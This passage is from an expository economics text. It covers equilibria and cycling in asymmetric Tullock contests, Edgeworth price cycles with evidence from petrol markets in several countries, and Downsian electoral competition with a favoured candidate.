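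Sahm explains that the equilibria for two unequal players were worked out over several earlier papers, with Wang finding the equilibrium for r between the limit and 2. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proved that the contest has only one equilibrium for any r up to 2. Feng and Lu (2017) also studied uniqueness, in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in two-player asymmetric Tullock contests with intermediate discriminatory power*. The semi-mixed equilibrium is therefore the only one for r up to 2 once the pure-strategy equilibrium no longer exists.

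For ω = 0.5, the equilibrium changes with r as follows:

| r | Strong firm spends | Weak firm spends | Strong firm wins | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 67% | 0.333 |
| 1.38 (the limit) | 0.277 | 0.139 | 72% | 0.416 |
| 1.5 | 0.265 | 0.167 with probability 0.79, otherwise 0 | 74% | 0.397 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 75% | 0.375 |

Behaviour changes gradually as r passes the limit. The weak firm at first stays out very rarely, then does so more often as r rises. Total spending peaks at the limit and then declines, because the strong firm can also spend less when its rival is discouraged. Sahm concludes that an organiser who wants the players to spend as much as possible will choose an r at which a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, while one who only wants the strong player to win will set r at 2 or higher. By this reasoning,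 some organisers have a reason to avoid contests that cycle, though a lobbying battle may have no organiser who can choose r.

### Beyond r = 2

When r is above 2, both players randomise, even if they are equal. As r grows without bound, the Tullock contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the bigger spender wins for certain and both players pay. If the firms take turns, each outbids the other by the smallest possible step until the bids pass ω. The weak firm then quits, the strong firm cuts its bid to almost nothing, and the bidding starts to rise again.

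In the all-pay auction's equilibrium, the strong firm spends a random amount between 0 and ω, with every amount equally likely. The weak firm stays out with probability 1 − ω and otherwise chooses its spending in the same way. If the weak firm spends b, it wins with probability b/ω. That chance of winning is worth b to it, so its expected profit is zero at every amount in this range. If the strong firm spends b, it wins with probability 1 − ω + b, so its expected profit is always 1 − ω. For ω = 0.5, the strong firm spends 0.25 on average, the weak firm spends 0.125, and the strong firm wins 75% of the time.

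These averages are the same as at r = 2, and Sahm reports that for every r above 2, any equilibrium has the same expected efforts, winning probabilities and payoffs as the all-pay auction. The individual choices are very different, though. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, studied two equal players who both value the prize at 1. In a symmetric equilibrium for finite r above 2, they choose only from an infinite list of separate amounts that approach zero. At r = 2.5, each player spends about 0.556 with probability 89%, 0.072 with probability 9%, 0.014 with probability just under 2%, and still smaller amounts the rest of the time. Both choose the top amount in 79% of contests, and then together spend more than the prize is worth.

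A player who spends between 0.072 and 0.556 does worse than one who spends either amount. The spending is too low to compete with a rival who spends 0.556 and higher than needed to beat one who spends 0.072. Ewerhart describes this as a disadvantage of being "halfhearted".

The list has to be infinite because no amount on it can be the smallest. If one were, a player who spent it would face a rival who always spent at least as much, and would win with probability p of at most 1/2 against each of the rival's possible choices. At a best response, the amount spent equals the average of rp(1 − p), so the payoff is the average of p[1 − r(1 − p)]. Since r is above 2 and 1 − p is at least 1/2, the bracket is always negative, and the player would do better to spend nothing.

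José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm showed in 2010 that a small change adapts this equilibrium to unequal players. Both players use the mix that would be right if each valued the prize at ω, but the weak player uses it only with probability ω and otherwise stays out. The strong player values the prize more but meets an active rival less often, and the two effects cancel. At r = 2.5 and ω = 0.5, the strong firm usually spends 0.278. The weak firm competes half the time, and when it does, it usually spends the same amount. Ewerhart (2024) proved in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies.

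### Cycling around an equilibrium that exists

When r is at most 1, payoffs have no dip, and a weak player reduces its effort gradually as competition gets stronger. There is always exactly one equilibrium, and it is in pure strategies. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) studies the case r = 1, in which a player's chance of winning is its share of total spending, as with raffle tickets. It shows that players who take turns playing best responses get close to the equilibrium very quickly if they are equal, but may cycle if they are not, even when there are only two.

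The best responses at r = 1 show why. The strong firm responds to x₂ with √x₂ − x₂, and the weak firm responds to x₁ with √(ωx₁) − x₁, or with zero if x₁ is above ω. If the firms are equal and one starts at 0.01, their successive efforts are 0.09, 0.21, 0.2483 and 0.249997, approaching the equilibrium of 0.25. The response curves are flat at that point, so a small error by one firm causes an even smaller error in the other's response.

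For unequal firms, the best-response curves are not flat at the equilibrium. If the strong firm's effort is slightly off its equilibrium level, two moves later the deviation has the opposite sign and is multiplied by (1 − ω)²/(4ω). This factor is above 1 when ω is below 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. At ω = 0.1 it is about 2. The strong firm then spends 0.083 in equilibrium, but if it starts at 0.080, its next efforts are 0.088, 0.071 and 0.102. The last of these is more than the licence is worth to the weak firm, which quits. A gap in stakes of about six to one is therefore enough to make the equilibrium unstable under alternating best responses, but no gap can remove the equilibrium.

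Slower adjustment can prevent best-response cycles. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, let every player move continuously towards its current best response, at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. They prove that any number of unequal players then converge to the equilibrium if costs are convex, which covers every r up to 1. Their proof shows that total regret, the sum of what all the players could gain by switching to their best responses, shrinks towards zero. Players also converge if they take sufficiently small steps, or if each responds to the average of the others' past efforts.

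In the example with ω = 0.1, if both firms move halfway to their best responses each time, they spiral in toward the equilibrium from nearby starting points instead of out. Elkind and colleagues argue that gradual movement is often the more realistic assumption, because a bitcoin miner buys equipment over time and a drug company can't hire or dismiss its researchers overnight. Their result does not help when r is above the limit, because there is then no pure-strategy equilibrium to converge to.

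For equal players, *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) shows that alternating best responses converge quickly under convex costs in general, not just when r = 1. With three or more players, the result assumes that a randomly chosen player moves at each step.

### Many unequal contestants

The rule that an active player needs a winning chance of at least (r − 1)/r becomes harder to satisfy as the number of players grows, because their chances must add up to 1. At r = 1.5, at most three players can be active. If r is above 2 for everyone, each active player needs a winning chance of more than half, so at most one can be active. But a lone active player would always prefer to spend less. He and colleagues use this argument to show that such a contest has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

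When r is between 1 and 2, it is hard to work out which firms take part. Suppose four identical firms, each valuing the licence at 1, compete with r = 1.5. If two of them spend 0.375 each, they deter the other two, and no firm wants to change its choice. But three firms spending 1/3 each also deter the fourth, though they only break even. Any two or any three of the firms could be the ones competing, so a firm's best choice depends on which of the others are already in.

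With unequal firms, each possible group of participants has to be checked separately. Every firm in the group must have a large enough chance of winning, every firm outside must prefer to stay out, and the chances must add up to exactly 1. In the contest with r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5, neither the strong firm alone nor the two firms together meet these conditions. Each additional firm doubles the number of possible groups.

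He and colleagues prove that this is a real barrier. In their model, each contestant has its own efficiency and its own r. If the number of contestants with an r above 1 and up to 2 grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of contestants, a computer can try every group of them in a reasonable time and find out whether an equilibrium exists. If it grows faster, the question is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no method finds an answer quickly in every case unless P = NP. The proof adapts the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target.

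An approximate equilibrium is easier to find. He et al. give an algorithm that finds efforts from which no one can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own effort. Its running time grows as a power of 1/ε, so each extra decimal place of precision multiplies the running time. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the hard cases, again unless P = NP. With two firms, by contrast, it is enough to check whether r ≤ 1 + ωʳ.

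### Contests over several battles

Many contests consist of several smaller ones. For example, two companies may compete on several technologies at once, with the reward depending on how many they win. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two players with different costs of effort who fight n Tullock battles simultaneously. A pure-strategy equilibrium exists for every gap in costs and every rule that bases the prize only on the number of battles won, as long as r is at most 1/⌈n/2⌉, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. The bound is 1 for a single battle, 1/2 for three and 1/3 for five. If r is above the bound, majority rule has no pure-strategy equilibrium once the gap in costs is wide enough.

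The equilibrium again disappears because the weak player would rather withdraw. A contest over three battles illustrates the bound. Suppose the weak player has a small chance p of winning each battle, so its chance of winning at least two is roughly 3p². In the only candidate for an equilibrium, its total spending is roughly 6rp² as a fraction of the prize, so competing is worthwhile only if r is at most 1/2. In general, a weak player who needs m victories and has a very large disadvantage will compete only if r is at most 1/m. If the rules may treat the two players differently, they can require the weak one to win all n battles, and Fan and colleagues' guarantee then covers only r ≤ 1/n.

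Splitting a contest into several battles can remove the pure-strategy equilibrium that a single battle would have. At r = 1, a single battle has this equilibrium however large the gap in stakes. But if the prize goes to whoever wins two of three battles, the weak player does better by withdrawing than by playing the candidate equilibrium, unless its ratio of stake to effort cost is at least about 0.65 times the strong player's.

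Fan and colleagues cite a result by Tilman Klumpp and Mattias Polborn that even equal players have no pure-strategy equilibrium under majority rule if there are enough battles. A player who spends slightly more in every battle gains a small edge in each, and over hundreds of battles that edge makes a majority almost certain. If the prize is instead divided in proportion to the number of battles won, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists for any number of battles and any gap in costs, provided r is at most 1.

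## Why do a large and a small seller keep undercutting and resetting their prices?

A small seller that cannot supply the whole market leaves some customers for its large rival, even if the rival charges more. The large seller may earn more by charging those customers a high price than by continuing to cut. It then raises its price, the small seller raises its own to just below that, and the undercutting begins again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. As in a contest, a gap between the players can remove the pure-strategy equilibrium, but here the stronger player is the one that stops undercutting and raises its price.

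### Bertrand's price game and Edgeworth's objection

In 1883, Joseph Bertrand considered two sellers of the same product who have the same unit cost and set their prices at the same time. Customers buy from whoever is cheaper. If the lower price is above cost, at least one seller can gain by charging slightly less than the other and taking the whole market. The only equilibrium is for both to charge that cost. Neither makes a profit, but a seller who raised its price would sell nothing, and one who lowered it would lose money.

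This argument assumes that either seller could supply everybody. Francis Edgeworth objected, in an essay published in English in 1925, that sellers usually have limited capacity. If one seller charges its cost and sells out, the other can charge more and still find buyers. Edgeworth concluded that prices would repeatedly fall and rise, without settling at cost or any other level.

In *Price Competition in a Capacity-Constrained Duopoly*, Osborne and Pitchik (1986) found the equilibria of this game for every pair of capacities. Suppose production costs nothing and customers want 1 − p units in total at price p. The large seller can supply k₁ units and the small one k₂. Customers go to the cheaper seller first. If that seller has capacity k and runs out, the other can sell up to 1 − p − k units at its own price p. If the prices are equal, the sellers share the sales in proportion to their capacities.

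### How the split of capacity removes the equilibrium

If even the small seller could supply the whole market at a price of zero (k₂ ≥ 1), the capacity limits have no effect and Bertrand's result holds. Otherwise, the only candidate for a pure-strategy equilibrium with positive prices has both sellers charging 1 − k₁ − k₂, the price at which demand equals their combined capacity. If both charged the same higher price, some capacity would be idle and either could gain by undercutting. If both charged less, both would sell out and could charge more. If their prices differed, either the lower-priced seller would sell out and could raise its price slightly, or the higher-priced seller would sell nothing and would do better to undercut.

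At the candidate price, both sellers already sell all they can, so neither would gain by charging less. The large seller might gain by charging more, though. At a higher price p it sells 1 − p − k₂ units and earns

p(1 − p − k₂).

This is largest at p = (1 − k₂)/2, where the seller also sells (1 − k₂)/2 units. If its capacity is no more than that, the candidate price is already at or above the peak, and raising it further would only lose money. The equilibrium therefore exists when

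k₁ ≤ (1 − k₂)/2.

Osborne and Pitchik describe this as a market with undercapacity. The small seller's corresponding condition, k₂ ≤ (1 − k₁)/2, then holds automatically. There is no pure-strategy equilibrium if the large seller's capacity is above the limit but the small seller could not supply the whole market at a price of zero.

Now fix the total capacity at 0.6, which makes the candidate price 0.40 however the sellers divide it:

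| Capacities | Large seller's profit at 0.40 | Best higher price | Profit at that price | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.1200 | none | – | yes |
| 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.1600 | none | – | yes |
| 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.1800 | 0.425 | 0.1806 | no |
| 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.2000 | 0.450 | 0.2025 | no |
| 0.55 and 0.05 | 0.2200 | 0.475 | 0.2256 | no |

The rows differ only in how unequal the sellers are, and the pure-strategy equilibrium disappears once the large seller has more than 0.4. A large seller benefits more from a high price because it sells more units at that price, while a small rival can take only a few of its customers.

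Unequal capacities remove the equilibrium only for some values of total capacity, K. In terms of K, the condition for an equilibrium is k₁ ≤ 1 − K. If K is 1/2 or less, every split of capacity meets this condition. If K is between 1/2 and 2/3, a wide enough gap between the sellers removes the equilibrium. Above 2/3, even equal sellers have no equilibrium, unless each could supply the whole market at a price of zero. The Tullock contest follows the same three-range pattern, with r in place of total capacity.

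### The price cycle

With a split of 0.5 and 0.1, the large seller can earn at least 0.2025 by charging 0.45, whatever the small seller does. Undercutting the small seller's price q earns it about 0.5q, which is more than 0.2025 only if q is above 0.405. So the large seller undercuts until the price falls to about 0.405, then goes back up to 0.45.

If the sellers take turns playing best responses and can charge only multiples of 0.01, their prices move as follows:

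| Move | Large seller's price | Small seller's price | Large seller's profit | Small seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.2025 | 0.0440 |
| Large seller undercuts | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.2150 | 0.0264 |
| Small seller undercuts | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.2021 | 0.0420 |
| Large seller undercuts | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.2050 | 0.0336 |
| Small seller matches | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.2016 | 0.0403 |
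| Large seller resets | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.2025 | 0.0410 |
| Small seller follows | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.2025 | 0.0440 |

Both sellers cut prices, but only the large one starts the resets. The small seller has no reason to raise its price first, because it sells everything it has as long as it is cheaper. If it charged more than the large seller, which has five times its capacity, it would get only the few customers the large seller could not serve. It raises its price only after the large seller does.

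When the large seller charges 0.42, the small seller's best response is 0.41, and the large seller's best response to that is to reset its price to 0.45. When the large seller charges 0.43, the small seller charges 0.42 and the large seller undercuts it at 0.41. Because of the reset, the large seller's composite response (its best response to the small seller's best response) jumps down from 0.45 to 0.41, crossing the diagonal, where the response would equal the large seller's original price.

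In this example, at a common price of 0.40, the large seller would gain only 0.0025, or 1.25% of its profit, by raising its price to 0.45. If changing a price cost more than that, both sellers would stay at 0.40.

### Random sales

If the sellers can randomise, there is an equilibrium, and its prices run over the same range, from 0.405 to 0.45. Let F₂(p) be the probability that the small seller charges less than p. The large seller must earn 0.2025 at every price it uses, so

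F₂(p) × p(0.9 − p) + (1 − F₂(p)) × 0.5p = 0.2025.

The first term is what it earns when its rival is cheaper, and the second is what it earns when it is cheaper itself. Solving the equation gives

F₂(p) = (0.5p − 0.2025) / (p(p − 0.4)),

which rises from 0 at p = 0.405 to 1 at p = 0.45. The same calculation for the small seller, which earns 0.0405, shows that the large seller's probability of charging less than p is only one fifth as high. One fifth is the ratio of their capacities. The probability reaches just 0.2 below the top price, so the large seller charges exactly 0.45 the other 80% of the time. The small seller charges less than 0.41 about 61% of the time.

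Osborne and Pitchik compare the large seller to a shop that usually charges its full price and holds occasional sales at random. Both sellers earn slightly more on average than the 0.2 and 0.04 they would get at a price of 0.40. But nobody can anticipate the prices in this equilibrium, whereas alternating best responses produce a regular sawtooth pattern.

The small seller can also gain by staying small. Against a rival with a capacity of 0.5, its equilibrium profit is k₂(1 − k₂)²/2, which peaks at k₂ = 1/3, so it would stop expanding there even if capacity were free. It earns 0.074 at that size but only 0.0625 if it grows as large as its rival, because the extra competition lowers the prices both can charge.

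### Where the capacities come from

David Kreps and José Scheinkman studied sellers who choose their capacities before they compete on price. In equilibrium, each seller builds just enough capacity to produce what it would have if both had chosen outputs and let the market set the price. With demand of 1 − p and free capacity, that is 1/3 each, which is just small enough for a pure-strategy price equilibrium to exist. Osborne and Pitchik extended the result to more general demand curves.

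Sellers who can plan their capacities can therefore avoid the cycle, but they cannot change those capacities quickly. If demand later falls to 0.9 − p, the limit on a seller facing a rival of size 1/3 drops from 0.333 to 0.283, and the pure-strategy equilibrium disappears. For this reason, Osborne and Pitchik expect high, steady prices in booms and random price cuts in slumps.

The effect of inequality also depends on who gets the cheaper units. Osborne and Pitchik assume that the cheaper seller limits every customer to the same quantity, such as two per person, because this leaves its rival with the least profit. Edgeworth assumed that some customers buy all they want from the cheaper seller and the rest get nothing. Suppose two sellers, each with a capacity of 0.3, both charge 0.40. Under Edgeworth's rule, a seller that raises its price to 0.50 keeps half of the customers, who buy 0.25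 units, so its profit rises from 0.12 to 0.125. The same price rise increases a seller's profit by about 4% however the total capacity of 0.6 is split. At this total capacity, there is therefore no pure-strategy equilibrium under Edgeworth's rule, whether the sellers are equal or unequal.

### Sellers who look ahead

A seller playing a best response considers only its profit at the rival's current price. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1988), models firms that also consider future profits. Two equal firms with no capacity limits take turns setting a price, which then stays fixed for two periods. Each firm reacts only to the other's current price and maximises its total profit over time, counting later profits slightly less.

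In their example, demand is again 1 − p, production is free, and the possible prices are the multiples of 1/6 from 0 to 1. A single firm would earn the most at 1/2. One equilibrium has these reactions:

| Rival's price | 1 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaction** | 4/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 or 5/6 |

The firms undercut each other step by step until the price reaches zero. Both then want the price to rise, but each wants the other to raise its price first, because the first to do so loses its customers and can be undercut. Each firm therefore randomises between raising its price and waiting. When firms are very patient, the one whose turn it is raises its price to 5/6 with a probability of about 70%. Over the whole cycle, the two firms together earn an average of about 52% of what a single firm would.

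Short-sighted firms would instead cut from 4/6 to 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and then stop, because cutting to zero would win the whole market but earn nothing, while half of the market at 1/6 still earns a profit. Maskin and Tirole's cycle therefore depends on foresight, because a firm gives up profit at the bottom of the cycle in the expectation of earning more after the reset. Edgeworth's cycle requires capacity limits but not foresight.

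A sawtooth pattern in real prices does not prove that the game lacks a pure-strategy equilibrium. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the firms are equal, the one-period price game has an equilibrium near cost, and the cycling strategies are themselves in equilibrium. The same market can also have an equilibrium with a constant price of 1/2. If a firm cuts its price to 2/6, its rival goes down to 1/6, and the first firm loses more in the ensuing price war than it gained. Maskin and Tirole show that both kinds of equilibrium exist whenever firms are patient and price steps are small. They regard their model as a theory of tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices up without an agreement.

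### When the firms differ in size

Eckert (2003), in *Retail price cycles and the presence of small firms*, changed one assumption in this model so that one firm gets more than half of the customers when the two prices are equal. Cycling equilibria still exist for every division of the market, but constant-price equilibria exist only if the firms are fairly similar in size.

A step in Maskin and Tirole's proof shows why a small seller would undercut a shared price. Suppose both firms charge the same constant price, and the small one gets a share s of the sales. If it undercuts slightly, it takes almost the whole market's profit for one period. It can return to the old price two periods later, and its rival, which always matches that price, follows one period after that. If the whole market's profit for one period is 1, the small firm gives up at most three periods of its usual profit, or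 3s, to gain nearly 1. A firm with a tenth of the market therefore gives up at most 0.3. If the firms are patient and the price steps are small, no constant price can last unless s is at least about 1/3. This condition is necessary but may not be sufficient.

The large firm, by contrast, keeps most of the customers at equal prices, so it has more reason to match a price cut than to go lower. In Eckert's model, prices therefore fall more slowly when the firms are more unequal in size.

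A gap in size encourages cycling if it affects only how firms share the market at equal prices, but it can discourage cycling if the larger firm's customers are loyal. *Edgeworth Cycles Revisited* (Doyle, Muehlegger and Samphantharak, 2008) adds customers who stay with one firm whatever it charges. When a firm cuts its price, it loses revenue from these customers, who would have bought from it anyway. A dominant firm with enough of them does better to hold its price steady and let a smaller rival take the customers who shop around. The paper also adds a second product, such as snacks from a petrol station's shop, which makes cycling more attractive because a station has more reason to draw in drivers with low petrol prices. *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (2025) combines loyal customers with operating costs and prices that can change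 only in steps, and shows that there are equilibria in which sellers hold steady prices above cost.

### Petrol prices in Canada and the United States

Most of the evidence comes from petrol stations, because they sell nearly identical products, display their prices on large signs and can change them at any time. They seldom run out of fuel, so Maskin and Tirole's model suits them better than one with capacity limits.

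In *Edgeworth Price Cycles, Cost-based Pricing and Sticky Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Noel (2007) followed prices in 19 Canadian cities over 574 weeks and used a statistical model to sort them into three patterns: cycles of steep rises and slow falls, prices that tracked costs, and prices that rarely moved. Cycles made up over 40% of the sample. They were more common where small firms had a larger presence, and faster and larger where there were very many small firms. Prices mostly stayed the same where there were few small firms. These results agree with Eckert's prediction, although the presence of small firms is only a rough measure of how unequal the competitors are.

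Doyle and colleagues describe studies of 22 gas stations in Toronto and 27 in Guelph, in which larger firms tended to start the price rises and smaller ones tended to undercut. In *Retail price cycles and response asymmetry*, Eckert (2002) found that prices in Windsor, Ontario, between 1989 and 1994 responded less to costs when they were falling than when they were rising, as one would expect if stations cut prices to win customers from each other.

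Economists at the US Federal Trade Commission studied daily gasoline prices. The revised version of their paper, *Edgeworth Price Cycles in Gasoline* (Zimmerman, Yun and Taylor, 2010), covers 350 US cities from 1996 to 2007. They classed a city as cycling if its median daily price change was a fall of at least half a cent a gallon, because prices in a cycle fall slightly on many days and rise sharply on a few. Only 34 cities met this test from 2001 to 2007, nearly all in the Midwest.

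In the longer data, no city cycled before 2000. Five Ohio cities started that year, and 40 cities in eight states were cycling by 2001. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the change may have been caused by a 1998 merger that created a large chain headquartered in Ohio, or by disruptions to the region's fuel supply in 2000, but they add that either would be difficult to prove. If Maskin and Tirole are right that steady and cycling prices can both be equilibria in the same market, a temporary shock could have moved these cities from one to the other.

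Zimmerman and colleagues also had data on who ran the stations in 31 cities. Each percentage point of market share held by independent stations was associated with a 1.3-point higher probability of cycling, or 2.1 points after allowing for income and population. The share held by stations that oil refiners ran themselves made no clear difference, but cycling was more likely where a few refiners dominated that group. This fits the idea that independents push prices down and a large network can pull them back up. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 31 cities and records ownership at a single point in time.

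Doyle and colleagues studied 115 American cities for a year from April 2000 and found that prices were less likely to cycle in cities with either the most or the least concentrated markets. Cycles were more common in cities with more independent stations that had shops, as their model predicts.

### Competition or coordination?

Large firms would also lead price rises if the cycle were a form of coordination, so seeing them lead doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The timing of the rises is more informative, because a firm in an Edgeworth cycle raises its price because it has fallen too low, while coordinating firms can tacitly agree to raise prices on a certain day or at a certain hour.

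Norway has the most detailed record. *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment* (Tveito, 2019) uses the exact time of every price change at almost all of the country's petrol stations from 2004 to 2017. At first, prices jumped once a week, on varying days. Then the largest chain, with about 30% of the market, began to raise its prices at the same time every Monday. The other chains followed within hours from the first week, and the largest chain led these jumps for 13 years.

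A second weekly jump was harder to establish. Over four years, various chains tried to start one on Thursdays or Fridays, and 65% of the attempts failed because at least one rival did not follow. Attempts succeeded more often when the same chain regularly led them. In late 2008, one chain took over stations from another and increased its market share from about 23% to almost 29%, making it clearly the second-largest chain. A few months later it led a jump every Thursday, and its rivals always followed.

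The Monday jumps had little effect on margins, but after the Thursday jumps became regular, margins were 8% to 18% higher than in the preceding period. Tveito concludes that the chain's larger size gave it more incentive and ability to lead. A chain that started a second jump lost only about 0.6% of its market share and could increase its margin by 41% for the rest of the week. Edgeworth's mechanism was partly present, since the irregular second jumps were more likely in weeks when margins had already fallen low, but low prices no longer triggered the jumps once they followed the calendar.

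German gasoline stations complete a price cycle every day. Linder (2018), in *Price cycles in the German retail gasoline market*, studied about 14,700 of them between October 2013 and June 2015. Prices fell through the day until six or seven in the evening, when all the brands raised them almost simultaneously. The pattern held in cities and in rural areas with few competitors, and the falling phase lasted about as long for every major brand. In Maskin and Tirole's model, by contrast, the length of the falling phase is partly random, and once prices reach the bottom each firm waits for the other to raise its price first.

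Linder suggests that stations compete for drivers who compare prices during the day, then charge more to commuters and night-time drivers, who do not. A single station could have that motive, but Linder doubts that all stations would raise prices together without tacit collusion. Independent stations kept cutting prices slightly longer than the big brands, as Eckert's model predicts for small firms. Kahl and Wein (2025), in *How to Reach the Paradise*, tracked stations in one German town second by second and found that price considerations were not the main factor in which station raised its price first, or by how much.

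Price wars can also be part of how firms learn to coordinate. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes leading petrol retailers who bargained through their posted prices for three years and fought several price wars in that time. They eventually adopted a new way of signalling price changes, and their profits then grew steadily. Someone who saw only the early years could easily have mistaken the price wars for ordinary competition.

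Successful collusion should raise average prices, but the evidence on prices doesn't settle whether the cycles are collusive. Zimmerman and colleagues found that prices in cycling cities fell by about one cent a gallon relative to other cities once the cycles began, though most of their estimates were not statistically significant when they left out the years after 2007. Doyle and colleagues found little relationship between cycling and average prices. Holt, Igami and Scheidegger, in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, compared ten methods of identifying cycles in Australian and German data and found that the choice of method can determine whether cycles appear to go with higher or lower margins. The American and Norwegian results may also both be right, because a cycle that begins as a price war can later become a schedule that sellers follow.

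Germany has restricted the resets since 1 April 2026. Stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. This makes cutting riskier, because a station that cuts its price in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) compares about 15,000 stations shortly before and after the change and finds that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel margins. The comparison covers only 28 days, and Austria's experience with a similar rule is inconclusive.

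## Why does a favoured candidate copy a rival who keeps moving away?

When two candidates offer the same policy, the more popular one wins. The favourite therefore gains by copying the underdog's position, and the underdog can win only by taking a different one. If the favourite's lead is small and neither candidate knows exactly where the decisive voter stands, each move by one gives the other a reason to move, so the election has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

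### Equal candidates meet in the middle

The standard model of electoral competition began with Hotelling (1929), *Stability in competition*, a study of two sellers on a line of customers. Anthony Downs applied the idea to politics in 1957. In the Hotelling-Downs model, policies lie on a line from left to right, each voter prefers the candidate closer to their own position, and the candidates care only about winning. The median voter has as many voters on the left as on the right, so the candidate who wins the median voter wins the election.

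If both candidates stand at the median voter's position, each wins half the time, and a candidate who moves away loses. If either stands anywhere else, the other can win for certain by standing closer to the median. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to stand at the median.

Palfrey (2005), in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*, describes laboratory elections in which candidates converged to the median, on average, even though they knew nothing about the voters' preferences. The voters learned only how much money the winner's policy had earned them.

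### A small lead starts a chase

Political scientists use "valence" for an advantage that has nothing to do with policy, such as charisma or a familiar name. In *Mixed Equilibrium in a Downsian Model with a Favored Candidate*, Aragones and Palfrey (2000) gave one candidate a fixed advantage δ. Every voter supports the favourite unless the underdog is closer to the voter's position by more than δ. The candidates choose their positions at the same time, knowing only the probability distribution of the median voter's position.

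Suppose there are three equally spaced positions, and the median voter is equally likely to be at the left, the centre or the right. The favourite's advantage is smaller than the gap between neighbouring positions, so it matters only when the median voter is equally far from both candidates. The underdog's chances of winning are:

| | Favourite left | Favourite centre | Favourite right |
|---|---|---|---|
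| **Underdog left** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Underdog centre** | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Underdog right** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the favourite takes the centre, the underdog can win only by going left or right and hoping that the median voter is there. Suppose the underdog goes left. The chase then has four steps:

1. The favourite is in the centre and the underdog is on the left, with a 1/3 chance of winning.
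2. The favourite copies the underdog and moves left, which cuts that chance to zero.
3. The underdog moves to the centre and now wins if the median voter is in the centre or on the right, a chance of 2/3.
4. The favourite moves back to the centre, the underdog's chance falls to zero again, and the underdog leaves for the left.

The favourite wants to match the underdog's position and the underdog wants to differ, as in matching pennies. Opposed aims alone do not cause the chase, because equal candidates have them too. If a coin toss decided ties, each candidate would win half the time when both stood in the centre, and one who moved to the side would win only 1/3 of the time. With any lead, however small, the favourite wins every tie. The underdog then has no chance in the centre and does better by moving left, where the chance of winning is 1/3.

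### The mixed equilibrium

Suppose the favourite takes the centre with probability p and each side with probability (1 − p)/2. An underdog in the centre wins with probability 2(1 − p)/3. An underdog on the left wins with probability p/3 + (1 − p)/6, because the favourite may be in the centre or on the right. These two probabilities are equal when p = 0.6.

If the underdog takes the centre with probability q, a favourite in the centre loses with probability (1 − q)/3, and a favourite on the left loses with probability 2q/3 + (1 − q)/6. These are equal at q = 0.2. In equilibrium, the favourite takes the centre 60% of the time and the underdog 20%. The underdog wins with probability 4/15, or about 27%.

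So the weaker candidate is usually the more extreme one. Both would like the centre because it is close to every possible median voter, but an underdog who chooses it always loses if the favourite is there too. The centre is safer for the favourite, who loses at most a third of the time there but loses two thirds of the time at the side if the underdog chooses the centre. If the underdog chose the centre more than 20% of the time, the favourite would do best to stay there always.

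### Testing the prediction

Aragones and Palfrey (2004), in *The effect of candidate quality on electoral equilibrium*, ran this three-position game in the laboratory. They varied the probability α that the median voter was in the centre and split the remaining probability equally between the two sides. The same indifference calculation as before gives p = (1 + 3α)/(3 + α) and q = (1 − α)/(3 + α), so the equilibrium predictions are:

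| α | Favourite in the centre | Underdog in the centre | Underdog wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/3 | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| 3/5 | 78% | 11% | 18% |

As α rises, the underdog gains more from an unoccupied centre, so the favourite has to be there more often to make the underdog indifferent. The favourite also risks more by leaving the centre, so even a small chance that the underdog will be there is enough to discourage the favourite from moving away to copy the underdog.

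The better candidate did choose more central positions, and both candidates' behaviour changed with α as predicted. Palfrey reports that the observed choices followed the predicted order in every treatment, and that the result held up with different groups of subjects and different instructions. (The formula in the survey lists the favourite's three probabilities in reverse order. This looks like a misprint, because the survey's description in words agrees with the table above.)

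The match was not exact. Aragones and Palfrey found some biases, which they explain with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. The match was still good for a mixed equilibrium, given that the employees in the inspection experiment shirked much less than predicted. But the result concerns how often the candidates chose each position and does not show that they chased each other in a regular order.

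### More positions and larger leads

The general result covers any finite number of equally spaced positions. The published version of *Mixed equilibrium in a Downsian model with a favored candidate* (2002) focuses on advantages smaller than the gap between neighbouring positions. Under certain assumptions about the median voter, the favourite tends to choose central positions, while the underdog's probabilities form a U shape across the positions.

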